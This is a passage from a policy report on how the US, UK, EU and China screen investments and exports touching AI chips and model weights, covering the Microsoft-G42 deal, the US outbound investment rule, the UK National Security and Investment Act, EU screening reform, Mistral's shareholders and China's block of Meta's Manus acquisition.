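Microsoft runs the machines, but G42 has a large stake in the buildings. CSIS found that Khazna, an Emirati data centre company, was building three sites for Microsoft with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts. G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna, and the state-owned telecoms company e& owned the rest. In February 2024, e& signed a memorandum of understanding with Huawei to make its network, including its data centres, more energy-efficient. An indirect link to Huawei therefore remained after G42 removed Huawei equipment from its own sites, though this does not mean that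 Microsoft's buildings contain Huawei equipment.

### The objections in Congress

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing on the deal. That same week, he and members of both parties advanced a bill to give officials clearer power over exports of AI models.

On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), they said G42 and its affiliates still had ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. They accepted that Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology in the first phase, but wanted "significantly more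 robust national security guard rails" before the second. They also asked the National Intelligence Council to assess G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any more technology went to the company.

The two chairmen asked for much the same threat assessment that CFIUS would have had to make if G42 had been buying a sensitive stake in Microsoft. The House Select Committee on China said the government should let the deal proceed only after that scrutiny. But Microsoft had already announced its investment, so the committees could realistically hope to influence only later transfers.

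White House official Tarun Chhabra had defended the deal in June, saying that working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was "generally a positive development", according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft said that it welcomed debate on new legislation and that the agreement required G42 to follow American rules as they changed. It later said that it had consulted members and staff of both parties and changed the agreement in response to their suggestions, but it did not specify the changes.

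Chhabra's argument has some support. A Microsoft representative told the CSIS researchers that Huawei was exploiting the delay in American chip licences to win back Emirati officials, and an Emirati official also described Chinese pressure. Microsoft had an obvious interest in faster licences, but Huawei had supplied G42 before and presumably wanted to do so again. The argument is a good reason to sell the UAE American technology, but a weaker reason to put the most capable models there before the protections are ready.

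### From licences to licence-free chips

Commerce used the licences as the lawmakers had hoped for only a short time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Press reports that Commerce has cleared chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE |
| May 2025 | The US and UAE announce an AI partnership, including a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi |
| September 2025 | Commerce grants Microsoft licences for the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips, on top of 21,500 under Biden |
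| November 2025 | Commerce approves chips for G42 itself |
| July 2026 | Commerce lets G42, Microsoft and others receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence |

The first licence was slow because officials feared the technology would end up in China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Microsoft said the 2025 licences came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which it did not describe. The November 2025 approval went further by allowing G42 to buy chips for itself. According to Inc. Arabia, G42 said these chips would come under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system it had built, which was approved under Commerce's guidelines.

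The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes close American allies. Commerce kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to most companies in the UAE, but exempted G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule contains no security standard for their data centres and does not mention model weights. It is unclear whether the conditions in Microsoft's earlier licences still apply now that it could ship the same chips without a licence.

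Unlike the American companies' exemption, which has no end date, the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise. Under the rule, if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep it. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that she thought Abu Dhabi was more likely to hold on to the exemption without restructuring (*A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

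If G42 moved its registration to Delaware but Sheikh Tahnoon kept control, it would still be foreign, as HieFo was under its Chinese owner. If American investors bought a real majority, they could appoint the managers who control the data centres, and CFIUS might be able to review later foreign purchases of G42's shares.

The rule cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran among the reasons for the change. Just Security doubted that the change served wider American security interests and warned that it could make it easier for China to reach American chips through Gulf data centres. Critics also point out that four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company started by Trump's family. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Officials gave up much of their power over the chips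 for reasons that had little to do with how well the chips were guarded.

### What the evidence on compliance is worth

The best public evidence that G42 kept its promises concerns its removal of Huawei equipment. Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that their staff had watched G42 strip out and discard it. G42 valued the Chinese hardware it scrapped at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already lost value.

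The sale of the Chinese investments is less convincing. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold them all, but Bloomberg reported that a new Abu Dhabi fund, Lunate, had taken them over. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so the transfer left him with the same Chinese business interests as before. It is not evidence of a leak, because owning shares in a Chinese company does not give that company access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

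The CSIS researchers also toured a data centre. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but doubted that commercial security would be enough against a foreign state's intelligence service. A tour could hardly settle that question, because it shows physical security but not who can log in to the systems.

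In February 2026 G42 offered to let American officials see how customers used its chips. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under-secretary, told Congress that this "common operating picture" would assure policymakers that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). G42 would use cryptography to track work on the chips and verify who had requested it. In April the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

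Such a system could catch a Chinese company training a model through a front company, the risk that export officials worry about most. It would be less useful for protecting weights. Copying a model file from a storage server does not require running anything on the chips, so a log of chip use might show nothing unusual. The system is also voluntary, and it would monitor clusters that G42 operates.

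### Who can check, and what happens after a breach

Microsoft is in the best position to verify compliance with the agreement. It runs its own sites, has a director on G42's board and, according to The Next Web, can audit how G42 uses the technology. It also has a strong reason to protect the weights, because a theft would harm its own models and those it hosts for other developers.

Microsoft has less incentive to act when G42 accepts a customer it should have refused. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and reporting its partner to Washington could put that business at risk. Independent auditors would help, but outsiders can't tell whether the Defense Department contractors who reportedly audited the sites work for the government or for Microsoft.

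The US government has its own sources of information on compliance. The American licence conditions listed in G42's documents include inspections, record-keeping and a duty to notify the Commerce Department of violations. Commerce also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. These measures work better for chip shipments, which an inspector can count, than for model weights.

If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek penalties in London without going through the Emirati courts and seize G42's assets in many countries. That is a serious commercial threat, but the US government is not a party to the agreement, so it presumably could not start a case, and Microsoft might prefer to settle quietly. Like a CFIUS fine, the penalty would not recover copied weights.

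Withholding chips is a stronger sanction because G42 needs more of them every year. The company told the CSIS researchers that it wanted 10 to 100 times the data centre capacity in its agreement with Microsoft. Stealing a model would put those plans at risk. Withholding chips would also make stolen weights less useful to G42, though not to another state with its own chips. Commerce can still restrict particular users and uses under other parts of the export rules, but in July it stopped approving each large shipment to G42 in advance.

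### Using such agreements elsewhere

The Microsoft deal shows that the US government can get security commitments from a foreign company without any power over the investment. The method suits projects such as Stargate UAE, where the foreign partner needs a steady supply of American chips and the weights have to be in its country. It would do little about a foreign fund's passive stake in an American developer, or about a careless American owner, because neither involves an export.

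Even for data centres abroad, the agreement would need changes before it could replace a screening decision. Commerce could write the main terms into the licence or exemption, so that a breach would violate American law as well as a contract. Auditors could report to Commerce and Microsoft at the same time. The terms should also explicitly cover model weights, limit remote access to them, and continue to apply if Commerce stops requiring licences for the chips.

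The April 2027 deadline gives officials a chance to ask G42 for this. If G42 has to apply, the Commerce Secretary will have 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense Department, a member of CFIUS, has no formal role. Commerce could make a security audit part of the application, but the audit would need to begin well before the 30 days started. The American companies on the list have no such deadline, and any weights in the Emirates are more likely to be on their machines than on G42's.

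## The US outbound investment rule and its AI provisions

The US outbound investment rule bans some American investments in Chinese technology companies and requires investors to report others. The rule is part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and carries out an executive order that President Biden issued in August 2023.

The government was worried about both the money and the "intangible benefits" that, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), often come with American investment and help companies succeed. A good venture capital firm, for instance, can introduce a start-up to customers, engineers and later investors.

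No committee reviews these deals. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) explains that investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or outside the rule.

### Who must comply, and which companies are covered

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to every "U.S. person", which it defines as US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A French engineer living in California is therefore a U.S. person under this rule, even though CFIUS treats the same engineer as a foreign national.

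An American parent company must take all reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making banned investments. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct the fund into a deal that would be banned for an American, but can avoid a violation by taking no part in the negotiations, paperwork or decision.

The rule covers a target company if it has certain ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau and does specified work in semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. A company has those ties if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run there, if the Chinese government controls it, or if people or companies from there hold at least half of its voting power, board votes or equity. A Cayman Islands company run from Singapore would therefore have those ties if Chinese citizens owned 60 percent of it, unless they were also US citizens or permanent residents. The rule also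 covers some holding companies outside China if more than half of their revenue, profit or spending depends on covered businesses.

Investors are liable only if they knew the relevant facts or had reason to know them. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which includes questioning the target, seeking contractual assurances and checking commercial databases. A Chinese laboratory's refusal to disclose how much computing power it used is a warning sign.

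### Banned, reportable and exempt deals

The rule applies when a U.S. person does any of the following with a covered company:

- buys shares, or notes that can convert into shares;
- makes a loan that brings a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or similar powers;
- acquires or develops operations in China that will create a covered company or start covered work at an existing Chinese one;
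- enters a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, that will do covered work;
- becomes a limited partner in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese companies in these sectors and later does so.

Most purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt, so an American can buy stock in a listed Chinese company that trains very large models. A limited partner's investment in a fund is exempt if it is no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for covered deals. Investors lose these exemptions if they get rights beyond standard minority protections. Americans may also buy out all of a company's Chinese owners, as long as the company is no longer covered afterwards.

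An investor must notify Treasury of a reportable but permitted deal no later than 30 days after completion, whereas compulsory CFIUS filings are due at least 30 days before completion. The outbound notification can come after the deal closes, so it informs officials about the deal without giving them a chance to stop it.

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to undo a banned deal.

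### The AI tests

The AI tests depend on what the target company develops, including how it intends customers to use the system and how much computing power, measured in operations, it used for training.

| Result | Intended use | Computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Designed exclusively, or intended by the company, for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the model trained mainly on biological sequence data |
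| Reportable | Designed for one of those uses but not exclusively, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or controlling robots | More than 10^23 operations |

If an AI system meets both a test for a ban and a test for reporting, the deal is banned. Reportable AI work is also grounds for a ban if the company is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign companies. The tests apply to the whole company, so an investor can't avoid them by funding a different product.

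Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai trains a general-purpose model that uses 40 billion parameters (individual weights) per token on 15 trillion tokens of data. A common estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, which here gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations. This is above the rule's reporting threshold of 10^23 but below its ban threshold of 10^25, so an American venture firm could buy shares in the laboratory and report the purchase afterwards. The deal would be banned if the data were mainly DNA sequences, or if the laboratory had trained a successor with three times as much compute (1.08 × 10^25 operations).

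The reporting threshold of 10^23 operations is low. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second, a thousand chips reach it in a little over two days. Ten thousand chips would reach the ban threshold of 10^25 in about 23 days. That threshold is a tenth of the 10^26 operations in classification 4E091, the abandoned export control on model weights.

These thresholds are a rough guide to a company's ability. A laboratory can train a model with little computing power by using the answers of a stronger one, and the text does not specify whether the computing power used to produce those answers counts. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) notes that recent gains have come less from training than from letting models reason for longer when they answer. The computing power used for that reasoning does not count as training.

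### Benchmark and Manus

Semafor reported that Treasury was looking into a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as doing research and building mobile apps. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the investment and had not notified Treasury. Officials asked the firm whether the rule covered the deal and, if not, why not.

Several American law firms had told Benchmark that the rule did not cover its investment in Manus. They argued mainly that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds a product on other companies' models. It used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned only some of them. The lawyers also argued that Manus was not a Chinese company, because its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

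The wrapper argument has some support in the rule. A company that builds on someone else's model is developing an AI system only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the model. Fine-tuning for internal use does not count, but Manus was building a commercial product, so the case depended partly on whether its fine-tuning was a substantive modification. If it was, Treasury would still have had to show that the system met one of the tests for use or computing power, and the rule does not state whether the original developer's computing power counts.

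The argument about location is weaker. The rule would still have covered a Cayman parent if Chinese citizens owned half of it or its managers ran it mainly from China. Semafor did not report who owned the shares or where the managers made decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers were right.

Treasury had difficulty justifying its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, according to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) by Rhodium Group, which studies the Chinese economy. Meta later bought Manus for $2 billion, and China tried to undo the purchase in April 2026, as Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) reports.

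Treasury issued its first penalty under the rule in July 2026, fining an American company $200,000 for not reporting that its subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The fine was more than twice the investment, which should make investors take small reportable deals seriously. But the case did not settle when a company that builds on other people's models counts as developing AI.

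### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Congress put the program into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The program had previously rested on an executive order, which a president could have withdrawn. The Act expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

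The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* predicts that this will make little difference to most investors, because sanctions already block much business with these countries. That depends on the sanctions staying in place. Days before Treasury proposed its new rule, Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal.

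The Act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and lets Treasury add other technologies. Dechert notes that it sets up a process for finding unreported deals, similar to the one at CFIUS. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) reports that Congress authorised $150 million for the program in each of the next two fiscal years.

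Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final regulations. It published a proposal in October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. Part 850 stays in force until the new rule takes effect and will continue to govern earlier deals.

The proposal would ban covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. It calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to use that term in certain documents. Treasury's stated reason for dropping the thresholds, quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently identify advanced models. The Shanghai laboratory's 3.6 × 10^24 operations would no longer matter, and the venture firm could not buy its shares.

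A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another company's model would also count as a developer, so the wrapper argument would probably fail. The proposal would also widen the definition of a Chinese company to cover companies under Chinese direction and those whose main business activities are in China. Rhodium thinks Treasury included this change to prevent another case like Manus.

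KSAT reports that the new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. According to Holland & Knight, however, that exception covers only deals that must be reported but are not banned, and AI investments would no longer fall into that category. Even a $10,000 purchase of private shares in a Chinese AI start-up could therefore be banned. Investors could still buy publicly traded shares, so the rule would mainly burden private and venture deals, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out.

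### Where the rule touches model weights

Part 850 does not screen buyers of American developers or control model weights as such. If a Chinese company offered to buy Tarn, the imaginary American developer, for cash, the outbound rule would not apply, because Tarn's shareholders would only be selling their shares. CFIUS would be the main safeguard. If the Chinese company paid in its own unlisted shares, the American sellers would be investing in a Chinese company, and the rule could ban the deal.

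The rule might also deter a large Chinese stake in Tarn. As worded, the definitions appear to treat an American company that is half Chinese-owned as a person of a country of concern. The rule could then bar other Americans from buying new private shares in Tarn, which would make Chinese investment a poor choice for a developer that expected to need American investment later. Treasury might read the definitions more narrowly.

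The rule affects model weights most clearly through joint ventures. Suppose Tarn and a Chinese software company set up a joint venture in Singapore. Tarn contributes a copy of its model, and the partner's engineers will train it further for Chinese customers. The rule covers the venture even though it is in Singapore. If the further training is a substantive modification, the venture is developing an AI system, and the rule bans the deal if that system took more than 10^25 operations to train. The rule does not state whether that total includes the computing power Tarn used before the venture began. If it does, and this takes the total past the threshold, Tarn would have to refuse the deal before its partner received the model.

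The rule could also apply if Tarn opened a Shanghai laboratory to adapt its model for local companies. The laboratory would have the necessary ties to China because it was organised there, even though Tarn owned all the shares. Tarn would break the rule by setting it up if the adapted model met the same test. The security concern is that the laboratory would need the weights or something close to them, and its staff, premises and computers would be under Chinese law.

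But in both cases a ban depends on whether the new business develops AI. A joint venture that only ran Tarn's finished model and sold access to it would probably be outside the current rule, even if the weights were stored in its Chinese partner's data centre. An unmodified copy of the weights is at least as useful to a thief as an adapted one. The rule offers little more protection when a deal only has to be reported, because Tarn could send the weights on the day the venture began and notify Treasury a month later.

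Tarn could also license its weights to a Chinese company for a fee, with no shares, joint venture or new operations. The outbound rule would not cover this because Tarn would not be investing. No general export control on weights has covered such a license since November 2026, though controls aimed at particular users might apply.

The October proposal would narrow this gap somewhat. It would cover joint ventures even if the partners formed no new company, so officials might treat a licence with shared profits and joint engineering as a joint venture. The proposal also exempts contracts that are secondary to a covered investment, but not contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge. A simple licence with no investment would probably still fall outside the rule. Treasury has asked for comments on what "contractual arrangements" should mean, so the final version could differ.

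The rule also reduces the risk that an investor who backs developers in both countries will pass information between them. A venture firm with an observer on Tarn's board and a stake in a Chinese laboratory might pass on Tarn's plans, or the names of its unhappy engineers, without meaning any harm. The rule makes new stakes of this kind harder to acquire, although it doesn't require investors to sell those they bought before 2025. It also exempts shares that an employee receives as pay, so an engineer could still leave Tarn for a Chinese laboratory and accept stock in it.

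### Objections to the rule

Critics who want tougher rules can cite these gaps and Benchmark's investment in Manus. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, compared such investment to funding Russia's space program in 1972, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Republican senators suggested Congress should act. The October proposal would address many of these complaints about AI start-ups but keep the exemption for listed shares.

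The opposite complaint is that the rule costs too much for what it achieves. Investors must investigate companies that may not want to answer questions, and a mistake can cost more than the investment. Reed Albergotti, the Semafor journalist who broke the Manus story, warned that even one day's delay could derail a technology deal, though he still thought Benchmark's investment needed vetting. He also wrote that $75 million isn't enough to do much in AI research. If he is right, stopping a deal of that size would barely slow Chinese AI.

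A flat ban would increase these costs because it would treat a company that makes a shopping assistant much like one that trains frontier models. It would be easier to apply, since investors would no longer have to estimate a company's training compute, but Treasury would lose information because investors would have no permitted AI deals to report.

The hardest objection to answer is that investors in Europe, the Gulf or China itself can fund a Chinese laboratory that an American firm has to turn down. Rhodium describes concerns that the rule makes Americans a liability in international business and puts them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. It expects the US government to respond by pressing trading partners to adopt similar restrictions.

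Supporters can reply that advice and contacts are harder to replace than cash. This argument is more convincing for a young start-up than for a large Chinese technology company, which already has customers and a reputation. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months, but that count can't settle the argument because it leaves out the investments that Americans abandoned and doesn't show whether someone else made them.

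The objection is much weaker when an American developer contributes its model weights to a joint venture. A Chinese laboratory that loses one investor can look for another, but no other investor can supply Tarn's weights if Tarn is barred from the venture. The provisions on joint ventures and subsidiaries may therefore protect weights better than the limits on buying shares do, as long as the final rule also covers ventures that only host a finished model.

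## Screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

An American developer that keeps its model weights out of a Chinese joint venture may still load them onto servers in Britain or France to serve customers there. Other companies train their models outside the United States. CFIUS has little authority over the sale of a foreign company that holds a copy, so the weights' protection from acquisition depends on the weakest screening regime that applies to any holder.

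### Compulsory notice in the United Kingdom

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has governed British screening since January 2022. A Cabinet Office minister decides cases with help from the Investment Security Unit. The Act applies to both British and foreign investors, whatever the price of the deal, according to Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. The minister could therefore examine a British private equity firm that planned to buy an AI laboratory and cut its security team, whereas CFIUS could not examine an American firm with the same plan.

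A buyer must notify the UK government if it passes 25, 50 or 75 percent of the shares or votes in a company that does certain work in one of 17 sensitive sectors. AI is one of the sectors listed in the government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*. The buyer must also notify the government if its votes in such a company would let it pass or block any class of shareholder resolution. The parties can't close until the government clears the deal, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. By contrast, parties who file with CFIUS on time may close after 30 days. A sale that closes without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

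The regulations limit the AI sector to companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A laboratory whose model finds software flaws for its customers probably qualifies, but one that sells a general writing assistant may not, however capable its model is. According to Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act* (2026), the government confirmed in March 2026 that it would narrow the AI definition further to avoid unnecessary notices, and it planned to put the legislation before Parliament later in the year. Fewer notices would free officials to examine riskier deals, but a list of purposes suits frontier models badly because one general-purpose model can serve every purpose on the list and hundreds of others.

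The minister can also call in deals that do not require notification, in any sector, if the buyer gains "material influence" over the company's policy. This can happen with a stake well below 25 percent.

If Tarn, the imaginary developer, were a British company that sold its model for finding software flaws, the state-owned company that wanted 30 percent and several vetoes would have to notify the government and wait for approval. In the United States, with no export control on weights, it could take the same stake without notifying the government. The state fund that wanted 5 percent and a board observer would be a harder case for the British government, because an observer who only listens may not have material influence. CFIUS could review that stake if Tarn were a TID US business.

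### How the minister could call in a transfer of weights

Unlike the CFIUS rules, the British Act covers control over assets on their own as well as over companies (Mills & Reeve, *Changes to the scope of corporate transactions*, 2026). If Tarn agreed to give a foreign company a copy of its weights for a fee, with no shares involved, the minister would have to answer several legal questions.

For the Act to apply to model weights, they would have to be a "qualifying asset". The definition includes ideas, information or techniques with industrial, commercial or other economic value, and the Act's examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights aren't mentioned, but they fit the definition easily. An asset outside the UK can also qualify if someone uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply people there. The Act could therefore apply to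 an American developer with British customers, although a British order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country.

The foreign company would also have to gain control of the asset, by acquiring a right or interest that lets it use the asset, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. A non-exclusive licence is enough, even if Tarn keeps the original weights and licenses them to ten other companies. A subscriber who sends questions to the model arguably gains a right to use it too, but the government is very unlikely to review ordinary subscriptions. Theft is a matter for the criminal law because a thief acquires no right or interest in the weights.

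The minister would need a reasonable suspicion that the transfer might endanger national security. The minister could call it in for review within six months of learning of it, and no later than five years after it happened. The minister could stop the transfer while officials assessed it, prohibit it, or allow it on conditions.

In July 2022 the government used this power to prohibit the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, a Chinese company. This was the first deal it blocked under the Act, and the company was not acquiring any part of the university. The technology was a design for a camera sensor that processes images itself, but the same legal reasoning would cover a licence of model weights.

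This power is limited because the Act does not require anyone to report a transfer of assets. Companies may report one voluntarily to get legal certainty, and the government has said that it expects to call in asset transfers far less often than acquisitions of companies. If Tarn and its customer did not report the licence, the minister might learn of it only after the customer had the file. Parliament could fix this by requiring notice before anyone transfers the weights of a model above a certain capability. Few companies hold such weights, so this would add little paperwork.

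### The British caseload

In the year to 31 March 2026, the UK government received 1,324 notifications, of which 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Officials reviewed 1,220 notified acquisitions and called in 54 of them for a full assessment, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. They also called in six unnotified deals that they found by monitoring the market.

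Final orders fell from 17 to nine, and only one of the nine blocked a deal, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Katten notes that the government's conditions on other deals include information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data. Both would suit the acquisition of an AI developer. The fall in orders may mean that the government is becoming more selective, as Dechert suggests, or that buyers are avoiding the riskiest targets, since HSF Kramer (2026) reports particular scrutiny of investment from China.

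Defence companies accounted for 58 percent of notifications, so little can be learned from these totals about how the government handles AI developers. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) estimates that a complex case takes about 110 working days, or roughly five months. That delay is tolerable when the buyer can't close in the meantime. But if the parties voluntarily notify the government of a licence for model weights, they could transfer the weights during those five months unless the minister made an interim order.

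A planned change to the rules for data centres may protect weights better than the rules for the AI sector do. According to Reed Smith, the government will extend compulsory notice to all data centres that third parties operate, and to certain cloud and managed service providers, with no minimum size. A foreign buyer would then need approval to take over even a small British data centre that held a copy of an American developer's weights. The approval would cover only the purchase of the data centre company, so a new hosting contract with a company that was already foreign-owned would not need notice.

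### National decisions under a common European rule

In the EU, each member state screens investment under its own law. The European Commission and other states can comment on a case, but the state where the target is located decides. A 2019 regulation set up this cooperation without requiring any state to have a screening law.

Regulation 2026/1386 replaces the EU's 2019 screening regulation. Negotiators reached agreement on 11 December 2025, Parliament adopted the text in May 2026 and the Council in June, and the regulation entered into force on 16 July, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*. Member states have until 17 January 2028 to bring their laws into line, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*, so existing national rules still govern most AI cases.

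All 27 states must now operate a screening law, and all have done so since Cyprus started its regime in April 2026. National Law Review's *Harmonised, Not Uniform* therefore places the regulation's significance mainly in its minimum standards. The most important one for AI is Article 4(15), under which states must require prior authorisation when the target produces, researches or develops the AI technologies listed in an annex (Baker McKenzie, *European Union Council backs major reform of investment screening*, 2026). Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening* reports that negotiators aligned this category with the EU's AI Act and focused it on general-purpose AI, though it describes the December agreement rather than the final text. If the annex keeps that focus, it will describe a frontier developer much better than the British list of purposes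 does.

The regulation also covers foreigners who invest through a subsidiary in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Such investments had been a weak point in screening. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not use its screening law to stop a Hungarian company with a Bermudan parent from buying a quarry business. A fund from outside the EU that bought an AI laboratory through a Luxembourg company might have relied on that ruling.

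States will also still differ in how long they can examine deals that nobody reported. They must be able to do so for at least 15 months after closing and can allow up to five years, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland*. CFIUS took four years to find the sale of Jupiter Systems. In a country with the 15-month minimum, the period for examining that sale would have ended almost three years earlier.

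The Commission's role is also limited because, according to its *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), member states will notify only cases that present high risks. This should keep dangerous deals from being lost among harmless ones. But officials in a small country must first recognise the danger, and they may see only the purchase of an ordinary hosting company, without knowing whose model is on its servers.

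### Mistral and its shareholders

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, supplied €1.3 billion of this for about 11 percent of the shares and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises on strategy and technology. American investors in the round included Nvidia and the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Microsoft made a small investment in 2024.

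French law requires an investor from outside the EU to get the economy ministry's approval before it takes control of a sensitive company or passes 25 percent of its votes, or 10 percent if the company is listed. An EU investor such as ASML needs approval only to take control. AI research counts as sensitive if it is for a purpose such as defence or security, and Mistral's work for the French armed forces should help it qualify.

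None of the publicly known stakes comes close to 25 percent, so France probably had no power to review them on size alone. France also has no equivalent of the American rule on board and observer seats. An American or Gulf fund that took ASML's 11 percent stake and advisory seat would probably not have needed approval either, unless the seat amounted to control. In a TID US business, CFIUS could review a stake a tenth as large if it came with the same seat.

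France is better equipped to stop a takeover and has been willing to block buyers from allied countries. In 2020 it stopped the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, a French maker of night-vision components. A bid for Mistral from an American technology company would face at least as much resistance. After January 2028, the new regulation will also require prior authorisation for such a bid if Mistral's work falls within the annex.

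How much French screening protects Mistral's weights depends on the model. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and screening can't keep these from a hostile buyer, who can download them. Other models are closed, but customers can use some of them through American cloud services, including Microsoft's, so copies run on machines that French officials don't supervise. Microsoft's cloud contract gives it a far more direct route to those weights than its shares in Mistral do. French screening would mainly protect Mistral's staff, unreleased models and methods.

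### China's decision on Manus

China has used screening to stop the AI company Manus from leaving. The US Treasury had already questioned Benchmark, the company's American lead investor. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* describes the company's history and the decision against it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Xiao Hong's company Butterfly Effect starts in Beijing, where its engineers later build an early version of Manus |
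| About 2023 | The founders set up a Singapore company of the same name |
| March 2025 | Manus opens to invited users |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and most of the staff in China move to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
| 8 January 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry says it will assess the deal |
| 27 April 2026 | China prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to unwind it |
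| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumes independent operations |

Neither company disclosed the price, which the press put at between $2 billion and $3 billion. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one with offices in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

The decision came from the office for foreign investment security review at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Under rules that took effect in 2021, foreign investors must file before they gain control of a Chinese business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that control includes a stake of less than half that gives material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last. The law does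 not allow appeals to a court.

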